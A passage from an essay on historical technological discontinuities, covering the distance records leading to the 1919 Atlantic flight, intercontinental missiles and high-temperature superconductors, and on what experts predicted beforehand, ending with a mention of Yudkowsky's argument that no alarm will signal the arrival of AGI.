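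Kokotajlo had this idea before he collected any data, so he was less likely to be fitting a story to the facts. But he knew the date of the first flight, and he had checked the Wrights' engine before he had the full graph. His research assistant could not find the power or weight of many early engines, and many of the steam figures are too low because they include the weight of the whole locomotive. His comparison with birds is also a guess about where the threshold lay. An observer in 1895 who knew the engine figures would still have had to judge that muscle was the right standard and that the remaining problems, such as steering, were manageable. Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic of the time raising those doubts, and he calls the case of flight weak evidence.

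### Extrapolating the distance record

After 1903 the Atlantic became a question of range, and there were figures to follow.

| Date | Pilot | Distance without landing (km) | Official record at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | Wilbur Wright | 0.26 | No |
| October 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 39 | No |
| November 1906 | Alberto Santos-Dumont | 0.22 | Yes |
| October 1907 | Henri Farman | 0.77 | Yes |
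| December 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 125 | Yes |
| Late 1909 | Henri Farman | 234 | Yes |
| September 1911 | Alexandre Fourny | 723 | Yes |
| September 1912 | Alexandre Fourny | at least 1,000 | Yes |

The early official figures misled anyone who relied on them. Scientific American's *The Latest French Aeroplanes and Their Records* reported Farman's 771 metres as the world record, although Wilbur Wright had flown about fifty times as far two years earlier. *Henri Farman, 1874-1958* notes that Farman won a prize in January 1908 for flying a kilometre in a closed circuit, which the Wrights had already done in 1904 without French officials watching. The later entries are more reliable. The 1911 distance comes from the FAI, the international body that certifies aviation records.

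The next step is to choose a width for the Atlantic. Grace uses about 1,600 miles (2,575 kilometres), which suits the narrowest part. John Alcock and Arthur Brown averaged 106 knots for about 16 hours on the first non-stop flight, or about 3,100 kilometres. A round figure of 3,000 kilometres is close enough.

These are the dates at which a curve fitted to the table reaches that distance:

| Flights included | Shape of the curve | Growth | Reaches 3,000 km |
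|---|---|---|---|
| Official records, 1906 to 1912 | Exponential | Doubles every 6 months | August 1912 |
| Longest flights known today, 1903 to 1912 | Exponential | Doubles every 10 months | Spring 1913 |
| Records from 1908 to 1912 | Exponential | Doubles every 14 months | May 1914 |
| 1911 and 1912 only | Exponential | Doubles every 26 months | Early 1916 |
| Records from 1908 to 1912 | Straight line | Adds 245 km a year | End of 1920 |

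Alcock and Brown landed in Ireland in June 1919. All four exponentials predict the crossing three to seven years too early, and the straight line predicts it a year and a half too late. The first curve doesn't match the data it was fitted to, since it reaches 3,000 kilometres a month before Fourny flew a third of that distance.

The choice of starting point matters more than anything except the curve's shape, because growth was slowing. The official record took about two years to go from a few hundred metres to a hundred kilometres, and nearly four more to reach a thousand. A curve that includes the early hops is therefore too steep at the end. In 1913 the French pilot Léon Letort set a record with a non-stop journey of 950 kilometres, still no further than Fourny had flown in laps. The ocean's width matters less, since using Grace's smaller figure brings the May 1914 date forward by only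 about three months.

Forecasts reconstructed today benefit from hindsight, partly because nobody in 1906 knew which experimenters to believe. Grace's Guide's *Early Flight Records* still lists an 1897 flight of 300 metres by Clément Ader, a claim that most historians reject. A forecast could also have been right by accident. An observer in October 1907 who drew an exponential through the last two official records, 220 and 771 metres, would have forecast an Atlantic flight for early 1914. The four good records of 1908 to 1912 give a similar date, but the 1907 forecast would have rested on two flights of less than a minute each.

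The war makes the forecasts even harder to judge. With the *Daily Mail* prize on offer, a crossing might have come sooner in peacetime. But Alcock and Brown flew a modified Vickers Vimy, a bomber developed during the war, so the war may also have provided a suitable plane sooner. If an exponential forecast put the crossing in 1914, we can't tell from the record of distances whether the war delayed the crossing or the forecast missed a real slowdown.

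In February 1914, according to the FAI, Bruno Langer stayed in the air for 14 hours and 7 minutes, close to the 16 hours that Alcock and Brown needed to cross the Atlantic in 1919. The ocean was further out of reach than this comparison suggests, because the 1919 crossing was short thanks to a fast aircraft. Letort averaged about 64 knots, and at that speed 3,000 kilometres would have taken 25 hours.

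### How large a jump could people expect in 1913?

The size of the coming jump was easier to work out than its date. Farman's 52-second flight in 1907 averaged about 29 knots, while the fastest liner averaged about 26 knots across the Atlantic in 1909. Aircraft therefore became faster than ships at around that time, though only over flights of about a minute. In 1912 Fourny averaged about 40 knots over 800 kilometres and was slightly faster over the last 100, based on the FAI's *Alexandre Fourny (FRA)* and the entry for 800 kilometres.

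The jump of 351 years implies that AI Impacts' trend line for liner speeds rose by about 0.22 knots a year. On that line, a crossing in 1919 at Fourny's speed would have been about 50 years ahead of trend, and one at Letort's speed about 160 years ahead. The actual crossing was faster than either. So in 1913, someone who expected an Atlantic flight but had no idea when it would happen could have predicted that it would probably be more than a century ahead of the trend for ships.

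The long wait created this lead. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' first aircraft had had the range to cross at its top speed of about 30 miles an hour, it would have been only six years ahead of the liners. It might even have been level with them, since its brief top speed overstates the speed it could have sustained across the ocean.

Once aircraft were in the record, later jumps were much smaller. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* finds jumps of 19 years in 1938, 25 in 1945, 19 in 1973 with the supersonic airliner Concorde, and 21 in 1974 with an American spy plane. The threshold explanation predicts these smaller jumps, because the aircraft of 1938 had to beat other aircraft and no hidden progress had built up behind a barrier.

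Planes could cross the Atlantic in stages before they could cross it non-stop, but this did not make the crossing faster. The first flight to do so, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, took more than ten days, although its longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

### Why a missile had to be fast

Unlike a cable or an aircraft, a ballistic missile can't cross the ocean at many different speeds, because it coasts most of the way. A short derivation explains Grace's figure of about 7,000 knots.

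Without air, and over flat ground, a missile travels furthest when it leaves at 45 degrees, so that it moves forward and upward at the same speed, h. Gravity, g, takes h/g seconds to stop the climb and as long again to bring the missile down. The flight lasts 2h/g seconds, and the distance covered is

d = h × 2h/g = 2h²/g

which gives a forward speed of

h = √(gd/2)

For Grace's 1,600 miles, the missile's speed over the ground, h, is about 6,900 knots. This is the speed that counts for the record. The missile moves about 1.4 times as fast along its sloping path.

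| Distance (km) | Forward speed (knots) | A missile or route of about that length |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2,360 | The German V-2, fired at London in 1944 |
| 1,200 | 4,720 | The Soviet R-5, first flown in 1953 |
| 2,575 | 6,910 | Narrowest part of the Atlantic |
| 3,000 | 7,460 | Ireland to Newfoundland |

A missile that could barely cross the North Sea was already about eight times as fast as the 288-knot aircraft that held the Atlantic record, and a rocket had to be at least twenty times as fast as that aircraft to reach America. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the first intercontinental missile would have been less than 100 years ahead of trend only if its forward speed had been below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

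That limit also allows a rough estimate of the jump in advance. AI Impacts' figures imply that it expected crossing speeds to rise by about 18 knots a year, so a 7,000-knot missile arriving in 1957 would be about 360 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts puts the first missile's speed at about 10,000 knots, or roughly 500 years ahead. It is unsure of the speed and suggests 5,000 knots as a low figure, which would still be about 250 years ahead.

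AI Impacts dates this event to 1958 in Grace's list of the ten jumps, but to 1957 in her description of the missile and on the page about military payloads. The earlier date is right, since the Soviet R-7 made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957, but the one-year difference hardly affects the size of the jump. Grace estimates that the missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

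### What an observer of rockets could have known

Grace writes that "you could plausibly have predicted the discontinuity ahead of time" by following the trends. An observer would have seen rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds, worked out how fast a rocket had to go to reach another continent, and expected the speed of delivery to jump when rockets reached that speed. She adds that if rocket speed had risen only in step with aircraft speed, there would have been no jump, because missiles would have crossed the ocean later or aircraft would have matched them sooner.

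She is right about the size of the jump, and the case is stronger than her wording suggests, because the size could be calculated from physics alone, without a trend. After 1944 the public also knew that large rockets worked, so anyone who could do the calculation had about 13 years' notice of the jump that would come if rockets' range kept growing.

The date was harder to forecast. Range went from about 300 kilometres with the V-2 in 1944 to about 1,200 with the R-5 in 1953, doubling roughly every four and a half years. At that rate, rockets would have reached 3,000 kilometres in about 1959. The R-7 was a couple of years early because Soviet engineers wanted to reach the United States from Soviet territory, which is much further than the width of the Atlantic, and built a far bigger rocket instead of extending the range gradually. Outsiders also couldn't follow the trend properly, because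 the Soviet Union kept its missile programme secret. The rival American rocket, the Atlas, also first flew in 1957, which suggests that by then the means were available to any state willing to pay for them.

The weakest part of Grace's claim is the step before these calculations, choosing which rival to watch. The semaphore telegraph passed messages between towers within sight of one another, much faster than a ship could carry them, and AI Impacts mentions it as a technology that could never have entered the Atlantic record. Someone who noticed only that it was faster than ships would have wrongly expected it to cross the ocean. Electric wires could go under water and rockets could carry more fuel, but semaphore towers needed land. The four successful cases can't show how many fast rivals stalled like this, because the record includes only technologies that crossed the ocean.

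## Was there any sign of high-temperature superconductors before 1986?

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance only below its critical temperature, which varies by material. Below that temperature it also expels magnetic fields. Physicists give critical temperatures in kelvin (K), a scale that starts at absolute zero and puts room temperature at about 293 K. A higher critical temperature makes cooling cheaper. The first superconductors needed liquid helium, at about 4 K, while anything that works above 77 K can use liquid nitrogen, which costs far less.

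A new superconductor enters the record as soon as somebody cools it and sees its resistance vanish. It has no barrier like the Atlantic to cross first, so it can't improve unnoticed before it qualifies. Any warning of the jump had to come from somewhere else.

### Sixty-two years of small gains

Mercury set the first record for superconducting temperature, 4.2 K, in 1911. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists niobium nitride at 16 K in 1941. In 1973, a thin film of niobium and germanium reached about 23 K. The film was an A15 compound, one of a family of materials with the same crystal structure. According to Stewart (2015), *Superconductivity in the A15 Structure*, this family held the record for 32 years. After 1973, the record did not rise for 13 years.

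Pickett's *Room Temperature Superconductivity Revolution* (2018) reproduces a graph that Bruce Friday sent to *Physics Today* in 1973. Friday drew a straight line through the record superconducting temperatures since 1911 and found that it would reach room temperature in about 2840. His line rises by about 0.31 K a year, so it reaches 35 K in about 2010 and 93 K just before 2200. Physicists found superconductors that worked at those temperatures in 1986 and 1987.

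An exponential curve through the values for 1911 and 1973 does better, reaching 35 K in 1988 and 93 K in 2023. But nobody had much reason to choose it, because it gives 14 K for 1955, when the record was 17 K, while the straight line gives almost 18 K. The curve was also about 9 K too high by 1985, since the record had stopped rising.

### The supposed limit at 30 K

The leading theory, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957, explains superconductivity by pairs of electrons. Vibrations of the atoms in the crystal bind the electrons together, and heat breaks the pairs up. In the simplest version of the theory, the critical temperature is

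T = 1.13 Θ e^(−1/λ)

where Θ is the typical frequency of the vibrations, written as a temperature, and λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations. Faster vibrations and stronger coupling both raise T.

Strong coupling also softens the crystal, which slows the vibrations down. Sadovskii (2025), in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors*, gives formulas from which one can work out the effect. Let Ω₀ be the frequency that the atoms would have without any coupling, and λ₀ the coupling calculated from it. The real frequency is then Ω₀√(1 − 2λ₀) and the real coupling is λ₀/(1 − 2λ₀). When the coupling is very strong, the critical temperature is 0.182 times the real frequency times the square root of the real coupling:

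T = 0.182 × Ω₀√(1 − 2λ₀) × √(λ₀/(1 − 2λ₀)) = 0.182 Ω₀√λ₀

The crystal becomes unstable when λ₀ reaches ½, so the critical temperature can't exceed about 0.13 Ω₀. That limit is 26 K if Ω₀ corresponds to 200 K, and 195 K if it corresponds to 1,500 K.

The limit on transition temperature therefore depends on the kind of material. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) puts it at about 25 K for typical A15 compounds, close to the highest measured in them, and much higher for materials with stiffer bonds.

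Many physicists nevertheless believed that critical temperatures had a general limit. Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson had argued that pairing by lattice vibrations could give critical temperatures of only around 10 K, which niobium nitride had already exceeded. Critics responded at once, and in 1975 Philip Allen and Robert Dynes showed that the theory set no limit. But Sadovskii writes that when the new superconductors appeared, most physicists still believed vibrations could not give more than 30 to 40 K. Cohen later accepted the criticism, but Anderson held to his view for the rest of his life.

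Even if the limit had been real, it would have applied only to superconductors that depend on vibrations. Sadovskii thinks the 1986 materials most probably depend on something else, such as magnetic interactions. So in 1985 theory gave no good reason to rule out a jump, and no reason to expect one in any particular material.

### From 11 K to 92 K in a year

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, which had studied oxides, compounds of metals with oxygen, for more than twenty years. Most oxides conduct electricity badly or not at all. In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) say that anyone who looked casually at past results would have concluded that alloys had reached their limit, since no material had beaten the 1973 record of 23.3 K. But several oxides were already known to superconduct, and they expected to find others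 with stronger coupling.

Bednorz and Müller began in late summer 1983 with an oxide of lanthanum and nickel. They replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, then some of the lanthanum with yttrium, a smaller atom. Both changes made the material conduct worse, and neither made it superconduct. By 1985 they were wondering whether the superconductor they were looking for existed.

Late that year, Bednorz read a French paper about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. He made samples within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurements until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample then fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, after changes to the recipe, the resistance began to fall at 35 K. Luckily, the chemistry had gone differently from the French group's, since the compound Bednorz had meant to make was not a superconductor.

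On 29 January 1987, physicists at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, working with Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston, made a similar oxide with yttrium in place of lanthanum. *April 1986* (Garisto, 2023) reports that it superconducted at 92 K, a temperature liquid nitrogen can easily reach.

### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts puts the yttrium compound at 93 K, which is 58 K above the 1986 record. At the previous rate of 0.41 K a year, that increase would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity is 140 years of progress.

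The rate of 0.41 K a year is the average from 1911 to 1986, so it already includes the gain from the first copper oxide. The average up to 1973 was about 0.31 K a year, the slope of Friday's line. At that rate, the 1987 jump would equal almost 190 years of progress. The 1986 jump, from 23.2 K to 35 K, would equal 39 years of progress, but 13 years had passed since 1973, so it was 26 years ahead of trend. On the exponential curve it was only two years ahead. Grace does not include the 1986 jump among the robust discontinuities.

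AI Impacts reports that the record rose by 5.7 K a year after the jump. That rate fits a line from 35 K in 1986 to about 200 K in 2015, but the 2015 value comes from a compound of hydrogen and sulphur under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the faster growth lasted seven years. The record rose from 35 K to 133 K by 1993, or 14 K a year, and then stayed there for more than three decades.

### The record among oxides

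In the 1970s, an observer could have followed a rival trend, the highest critical temperature of any oxide. *Superconductivity above 10 K in Non-Cuprate Oxides* (Johnston, 2010) and *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides* (Bussmann-Holder and Müller, 2010) together provide most of the data for it.

| Year | Oxide | Critical temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Strontium titanium oxide | 0.3 |
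| 1967 | Rubidium tungsten oxide | 6.6 |
| 1973 | Lithium titanium oxide | 13.7 |
| 1975 | Barium lead bismuth oxide | about 13 |
| 1986 | Barium lanthanum copper oxide | 35 |

Niobium oxide superconducted at about 1 K, which is a fairer starting value than 0.3 K. A straight line from 1 K in 1964 to 13.7 K in 1973 rises by 1.4 K a year. It overtakes the alloys in about 1980, passes 30 K in about 1985 and reaches 35 K in 1988. A forecaster who drew this line in 1973 would have predicted the first copper oxide well.

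By 1985, though, an observer would have had reason to abandon the trend line. The oxide record had not risen for twelve years, and the line was about 17 K too high. Chu's group in Houston could not get barium lead bismuth oxide to superconduct above 13 K. When other physicists tried to improve the oxide by changing its proportions, it stopped conducting.

Each oxide record also came from a different compound, whereas aircraft were one technology that kept improving. Two of the discoveries were partly accidents. Johnston was a student trying to make a superconducting sulphide when the powder reacted with air. He melted it and found a superconductor at 11 K, which turned out to be lithium titanium oxide. Arthur Sleight, who found the 1975 compound, was looking for an oxide that switches between conducting and insulating. According to *Electron-Phonon Superconductivity*, many physicists now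 put the older oxides and the copper oxides in separate classes. If they are right, the line joined largely unrelated materials.

The work on oxides contained one good clue about where to search. In about 80% of the oxides and similar compounds that Johnston listed, the composition with the highest critical temperature was the conducting one closest to becoming an insulator. The copper oxides later followed the same rule. The rule did not show how high the critical temperature could go.

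Few people were looking for superconductors among oxides. Bernd Matthias, the most successful discoverer of superconductors, had rules for finding better ones that favoured metals with a cubic crystal structure and excluded oxides. Stewart describes attempts to make an A15 compound of niobium and silicon by explosive compression, because theorists expected it to superconduct at 31 to 35 K. A well-informed person in 1985 could therefore have found reasons to expect a record in the low 30s K, but none of these trends suggested one near 93 K.

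### The first copper oxide as a warning

The 26-year jump in superconducting temperature was the best warning of the 140-year jump that followed. How much notice people had depended on when they heard about the earlier jump and believed it.

| Observer | First evidence | Notice before 29 January 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Bednorz and Müller | Fall in resistance at 35 K, around the end of January 1986 | About a year |
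| Readers of the journal | Paper published in June 1986 | About seven months |
| Paul Chu | Read the paper on 8 November 1986 | Twelve weeks |
| Readers of the *Asahi Shimbun*, a Japanese newspaper | Report of a confirmation in Tokyo, 28 November 1986 | Nine weeks |

Almost nobody followed up on the paper in the first five months after it came out. Garisto says that it received no citations in 1986 and over 1,000 in 1987. Its title was cautious ("Possible high Tc superconductivity in the Ba−La−Cu−O system"), and the researchers had not yet been able to test whether the material pushed out magnetic fields. According to Europhysics News (1988), the resistance reached zero only near 10 K. Other laboratories had also been unable to repeat many earlier claims of high-temperature superconductivity.

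Bednorz and Müller's paper contained a good sign that the effect was real. When they passed a larger current through the sample, the fall in resistance started at a lower temperature, as it should in a superconductor. In September 1986 they used a new instrument to make the magnetic test, and the material passed. Their audiences were still sceptical at first.

Once other groups took the result seriously, the transition temperature rose within weeks. Replacing barium with strontium brought it to about 40 K. Anderson (2010), in *Personal history of my engagement with cuprate superconductivity, 1986-2010*, recalls that Bob Cava, a ceramicist at Bell Labs, left a visiting Japanese physicist's talk early to start his furnaces, and had added nearly ten degrees before the end of the year. Chu put the original compound under pressure and reached almost 50 K. Anyone following these results in December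 could see a short but very steep trend.

Chu (2017) says in *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* that he told Müller by telephone on 10 December 1986 that he was full of confidence about reaching 77 K. The yttrium compound, which passed that temperature, came seven weeks later. Chu's forecast looks less like extrapolation than the judgement of an experimenter who had unpublished results and had just seen how easily the transition temperature moved. Müller, who had discovered the new class of superconductors but did not have those results, admitted a few months after the call that he had thought Chu over-optimistic.

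### The jump that calculations announced

Theory did point to a later record. Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so it vibrates fastest, and by the reasoning above it should allow the highest critical temperatures. Neil Ashcroft proposed metallic hydrogen as a superconductor in 1968, and Bednorz and Müller trace Müller's first interest in superconductivity near 100 K to a 1971 calculation about metallic hydrogen. But turning hydrogen into a metal takes millions of atmospheres of pressure, so Ashcroft later suggested hydrogen-rich compounds.

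Choosing a compound required calculations that nobody could do at the time. Pickett writes that in 1980 theorists still had to take the vibration frequencies from experiments. By the 1990s they could compute them, and in the following decade they could calculate the critical temperature of a suitable material to within perhaps 5%. People outside the field could have followed this enabling trend in the journals.

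In 2014 Yanming Ma's group calculated that hydrogen sulphide would superconduct at about 80 K under pressure, which prompted Mikhail Eremets's group to try it. Tian Cui's group then calculated about 200 K for a related compound, H₃S, at about two million atmospheres. Eremets's group reported 190 K in a preprint that December and 203 K in *Nature* in 2015. Calculation also came before measurement for two more hydrogen compounds, LaH₁₀ and YH₉ (Pickett, 2022, *Room Temperature Superconductivity*).

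The general idea was 46 years old, but the specific forecast of 200 K came less than a year before the experimental result. The first forecast, of 80 K, was less than half the measured temperature. In 2017 Chu noted that only one other laboratory had reproduced the fall in resistance, and he thought the magnetic evidence left the matter open. Pickett's 2022 account treats the prediction as confirmed.

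By AI Impacts' method, the 2015 result was hardly a jump. It was 39 K above the highest critical temperature under pressure, which had been 164 K since 1994. The best value at any pressure had risen by an average of 1.9 K a year from 1911 to 1994, and at that rate it would rise about 40 K in 21 years. The theorists predicted this roughly on-trend advance, but nobody predicted the copper oxide advance that was 140 years ahead of the trend. One reason is that physicists understand how hydrogen compounds superconduct, so they could search for good ones on a computer. Chu wrote thirty years after the discovery of the copper oxides that there was still no commonly accepted theory of how they superconduct.

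### The record in 2026

The record looks quite different depending on whether high pressure counts.

| Year | Material | At ordinary pressure (K) | Under high pressure (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 | |
| 1993 | Mercury barium calcium copper oxide | 133 | |
| 1994 | The same mercury compound | | 164 |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulphide (H₃S) | | 203 |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride (LaH₁₀) | | 260 |
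| 2026 | The mercury compound after pressure quenching | 151 | |

Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) raised the ordinary-pressure record from 133 K to 151 K in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They squeezed the mercury compound to between 100,000 and 300,000 atmospheres, cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure very quickly. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, a slow release gives the atoms time to return to their usual arrangement, while a fast one traps many small defects that seem to preserve the higher critical temperature.

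The new state is fragile. One sample kept most of its gain for three days at 77 K, but another dropped from 147 K to 143 K after warming to room temperature. The advance had a visible forerunner. After trying the method on several other materials, Deng and colleagues chose the mercury compound because it was well known to reach 164 K under pressure. The gain of 18 K in 33 years is also well below the average rate since 1911, so it was not a discontinuity.

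### False alarms

The same experiments produced a signal at 172 K in one sample. The signal disappeared when Deng and colleagues cooled the sample again, and they have not managed to reproduce it. They report it as unresolved.

In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers saying that LK-99, a compound of lead, phosphorus and oxygen with some copper, superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K. A video of a pellet partly lifting off a magnet spread widely, and dozens of laboratories tried to make the material. Within about a month they had traced the reported sudden fall in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, which changes structure near 400 K. Purer samples were insulators.

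The 1986 report had some of the same weaknesses. The samples were mixtures, the main evidence was a fall in resistance, and the report lacked the magnetic test. An observer who took every such claim as a warning would have been wrong many times before 1986 and again in 2023. One who waited for an independent laboratory to confirm each result would have rejected LK-99 and still accepted the 1986 result nine weeks before the yttrium compound.

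## What did informed people expect before the jumps?

Some of the most famous doubts about flight, nuclear energy and long-range missiles came from people who knew the subject well, a few of them within four years of success. The evidence for these doubts is uneven, since some were printed at the time and others come from memories recorded years later, when the outcome was known.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

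In July 1901 the Wright brothers took a new glider to the North Carolina coast. It produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and in August they went home close to giving up. Wilbur made a gloomy forecast around that time, but the accounts of it come from later. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account, in which he said he had predicted that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying it would not happen within a thousand years.

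Wilbur's own two versions roughly agree, since he was 34 in 1901. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives both "lifetime" and "a thousand years", but Time quotes Wilbur as saying only "a thousand years".

What the Wrights lacked in 1901 was a correct constant. They worked out lift from the formula

L = k × A × V² × C

where A is the wing area, V is the speed, and C comes from Lilienthal's measurements of wings. The constant k, called Smeaton's coefficient, says how hard moving air pushes on a surface. The usual value was 0.005, and the brothers' own work later gave about 0.0033, so their calculations had promised about 50% too much lift from this error alone.

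Octave Chanute, an engineer who had watched the 1901 glides, was more hopeful. He told the brothers that nobody had ever got better results, and at the end of August he invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers in Chicago. Chanute gave a reason for hope in his introduction, printed with Wright (1901), *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. Engineers had long thought that no motor was light enough for flight, he said, and fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, but engines had changed greatly since then. He spoke about a month after Wilbur had despaired. Preparing the speech made Wilbur go back over everything the brothers had done, and they carried on.

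### Newcomb's proof

Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in 1901, before the first airplane flight. He pointed out that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, which favors small machines. He concluded that the first successful flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a person would require "some new metal or some new force".

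The law of squares and cubes is correct, but a larger machine can make up for it by flying faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine doubled in every dimension must fly √2 times as fast, or 41% faster. If drag stays in the same proportion to weight, the engine must supply 8 × 1.41, or about 11 times, the power. An engine eight times as heavy must therefore give 41% more power per pound. The Wrights' engine of 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower, a quarter of the figure for Chanute's old marine engine. Considering the engine alone, that improvement is enough for four doublings in size.

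Newcomb also imagined the wing as a thin metal sheet that had to be as stiff as a board. The Wrights instead stretched cloth over wooden ribs and made two wings rigid with struts and wires. Newcomb's prediction about the insect was already out of date when he wrote it. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-powered models weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile.

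Newcomb also pointed to the history of invention. People had wanted to fly for thousands of years and had failed, he wrote, while nobody had thought to ask for the great inventions of the nineteenth century. He compared flight to squaring the circle, which mathematicians attempted for centuries before proving it impossible.

Newcomb returned to the subject in October 1903, eight weeks before the first flight. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage in which he asks how a pilot could ever stop, since the machine stays up only by moving and will fall "a dead mass" when it slows. Lilienthal and the Wrights had by then landed gliders many hundreds of times, so glider pilots already had the data to answer his question. *The Prospects for Flying*, a Utah newspaper's summary, reported his argument along with the view that the outlook was very gloomy. But Newcomb did not say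 that people would never fly, and in the same article he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird.

On 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac, the New York Times published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial that made fun of the pilot's cork jacket and put success one to ten million years away. The writer was a journalist joking about a crash and had no special knowledge of the work, though the editorial often appears in lists of failed forecasts.

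News of the brothers' success didn't reach many of these doubters for years. Newcomb reprinted his argument in *Side-Lights on Astronomy* in 1906. In October 1908, *The Limits of Flight*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, contrasted his continuing doubts with the public's new belief in great progress. Wilbur had begun flying before crowds in France that summer, and Air & Space Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* describes these as the brothers' first official public flights.

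All these forecasts concern whether a heavy machine could fly at all, not the 1919 Atlantic crossing, which is the jump in the record. By 1913 the *Daily Mail* prize was on offer, and informed people had a very different view of that question.

### Moonshine, a remote possibility and a very large factory

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. *The Times* reported it the next day. He was talking about firing particles such as protons at atoms, though he is sometimes quoted as if he had dismissed fission, which nobody had yet discovered. A proton that hit a nucleus could release more energy than it carried, but so few hit that the process used far more energy than it produced. He was right about that method, but he knew of no way for one reaction to set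 off the next.

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within weeks of reading a newspaper report that, he later said, annoyed him into it. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it, and an element that gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he didn't know which element would work. In December 1938, at almost the same time as the discovery of uranium fission in Berlin, he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent no longer seemed worth keeping. He withdrew the letter early in 1939.

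In the first weeks of 1939, Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was unlikely. According to Szilard, who told the story about twenty years later, Fermi called it a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi gave the ten per cent estimate before anyone had shown that uranium releases spare neutrons when it splits. Experiments in Paris and New York showed this by March, so his estimate was out of date within about two months.

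Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who worked out that only the rare uranium-235 splits readily, doubted that anyone could separate enough of it for a bomb. Edward Teller recalled him saying in 1939 that doing so would mean turning the whole country into a factory, and remarking years later, when he saw the American project, that they had done just that. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Bohr was right about the difficulty, but he underestimated how much a government at war would spend, and in 1939 he didn't know how much uranium-235 a bomb needed.

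Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, estimated in a secret memorandum for the British government in March 1940 that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was about 600 grams. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times as much. They were wrong mainly because they assumed that fast neutrons cause fission far more readily than they do. They still correctly concluded that a bomb was practical, while Bohr had reached the wrong conclusion despite a sound view of the engineering. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum led to a British committee, which reported in 1941 that material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, about a year and a half earlier than it was.

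### Missiles and the weight of the warhead

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during World War II, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to fire a rocket 3,000 miles and land an atomic bomb on a chosen city. He was confident it would not happen for a very long time and said Americans could leave it out of their thinking. The Soviet Union successfully flew the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile, in August 1957.

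Bush had good reasons for doubt. The V-2 could carry about a ton for 300 kilometres, while the Nagasaki bomb weighed more than four tons. A rocket would also have had to land close to its target for a bomb of that power to destroy it.

The hydrogen bomb changed both requirements. In February 1954 a committee of scientists led by the mathematician John von Neumann advised the US Air Force that the country could have an intercontinental missile by around 1960 if it gave the work enough money and urgency. Physicists now expected a warhead that weighed less than a ton and exploded with the force of a million tons of TNT, 50 times the force of the Nagasaki bomb. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its force, so this warhead could do the same damage 3.7 times as far away. The committee accepted a miss of a few miles, where the Air Force had asked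 for about 1,500 feet. The first American intercontinental missile entered service in 1959.

In 1945 Bush did not know about the light hydrogen warhead, which would make the missile practical. The committee did know about it but, like any American body, had little access to Soviet work, and the Soviet missile flew first.

The amount of notice was very different for insiders and the public:

| Event | Notice to insiders | Notice to the public |
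|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | About 1 year, from the Wrights' controllable glider of 1902 | None, and most people did not see proof until nearly 5 years afterwards |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, June 1919 | About 6 years that pilots would try | About 6 years, from the *Daily Mail* prize of 1913 |
| First atomic test, July 1945 | 5.3 years, from Frisch and Peierls | About 6 years that a bomb was conceivable, none that one was near |
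| First intercontinental missile, August 1957 | 3.5 years, from the American committee | About 2 years that governments were trying, none of the Soviet test |

### The argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses several of these stories in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual work people can. He argues that people who plan to start worrying when AGI is near are waiting for a signal that will never come.

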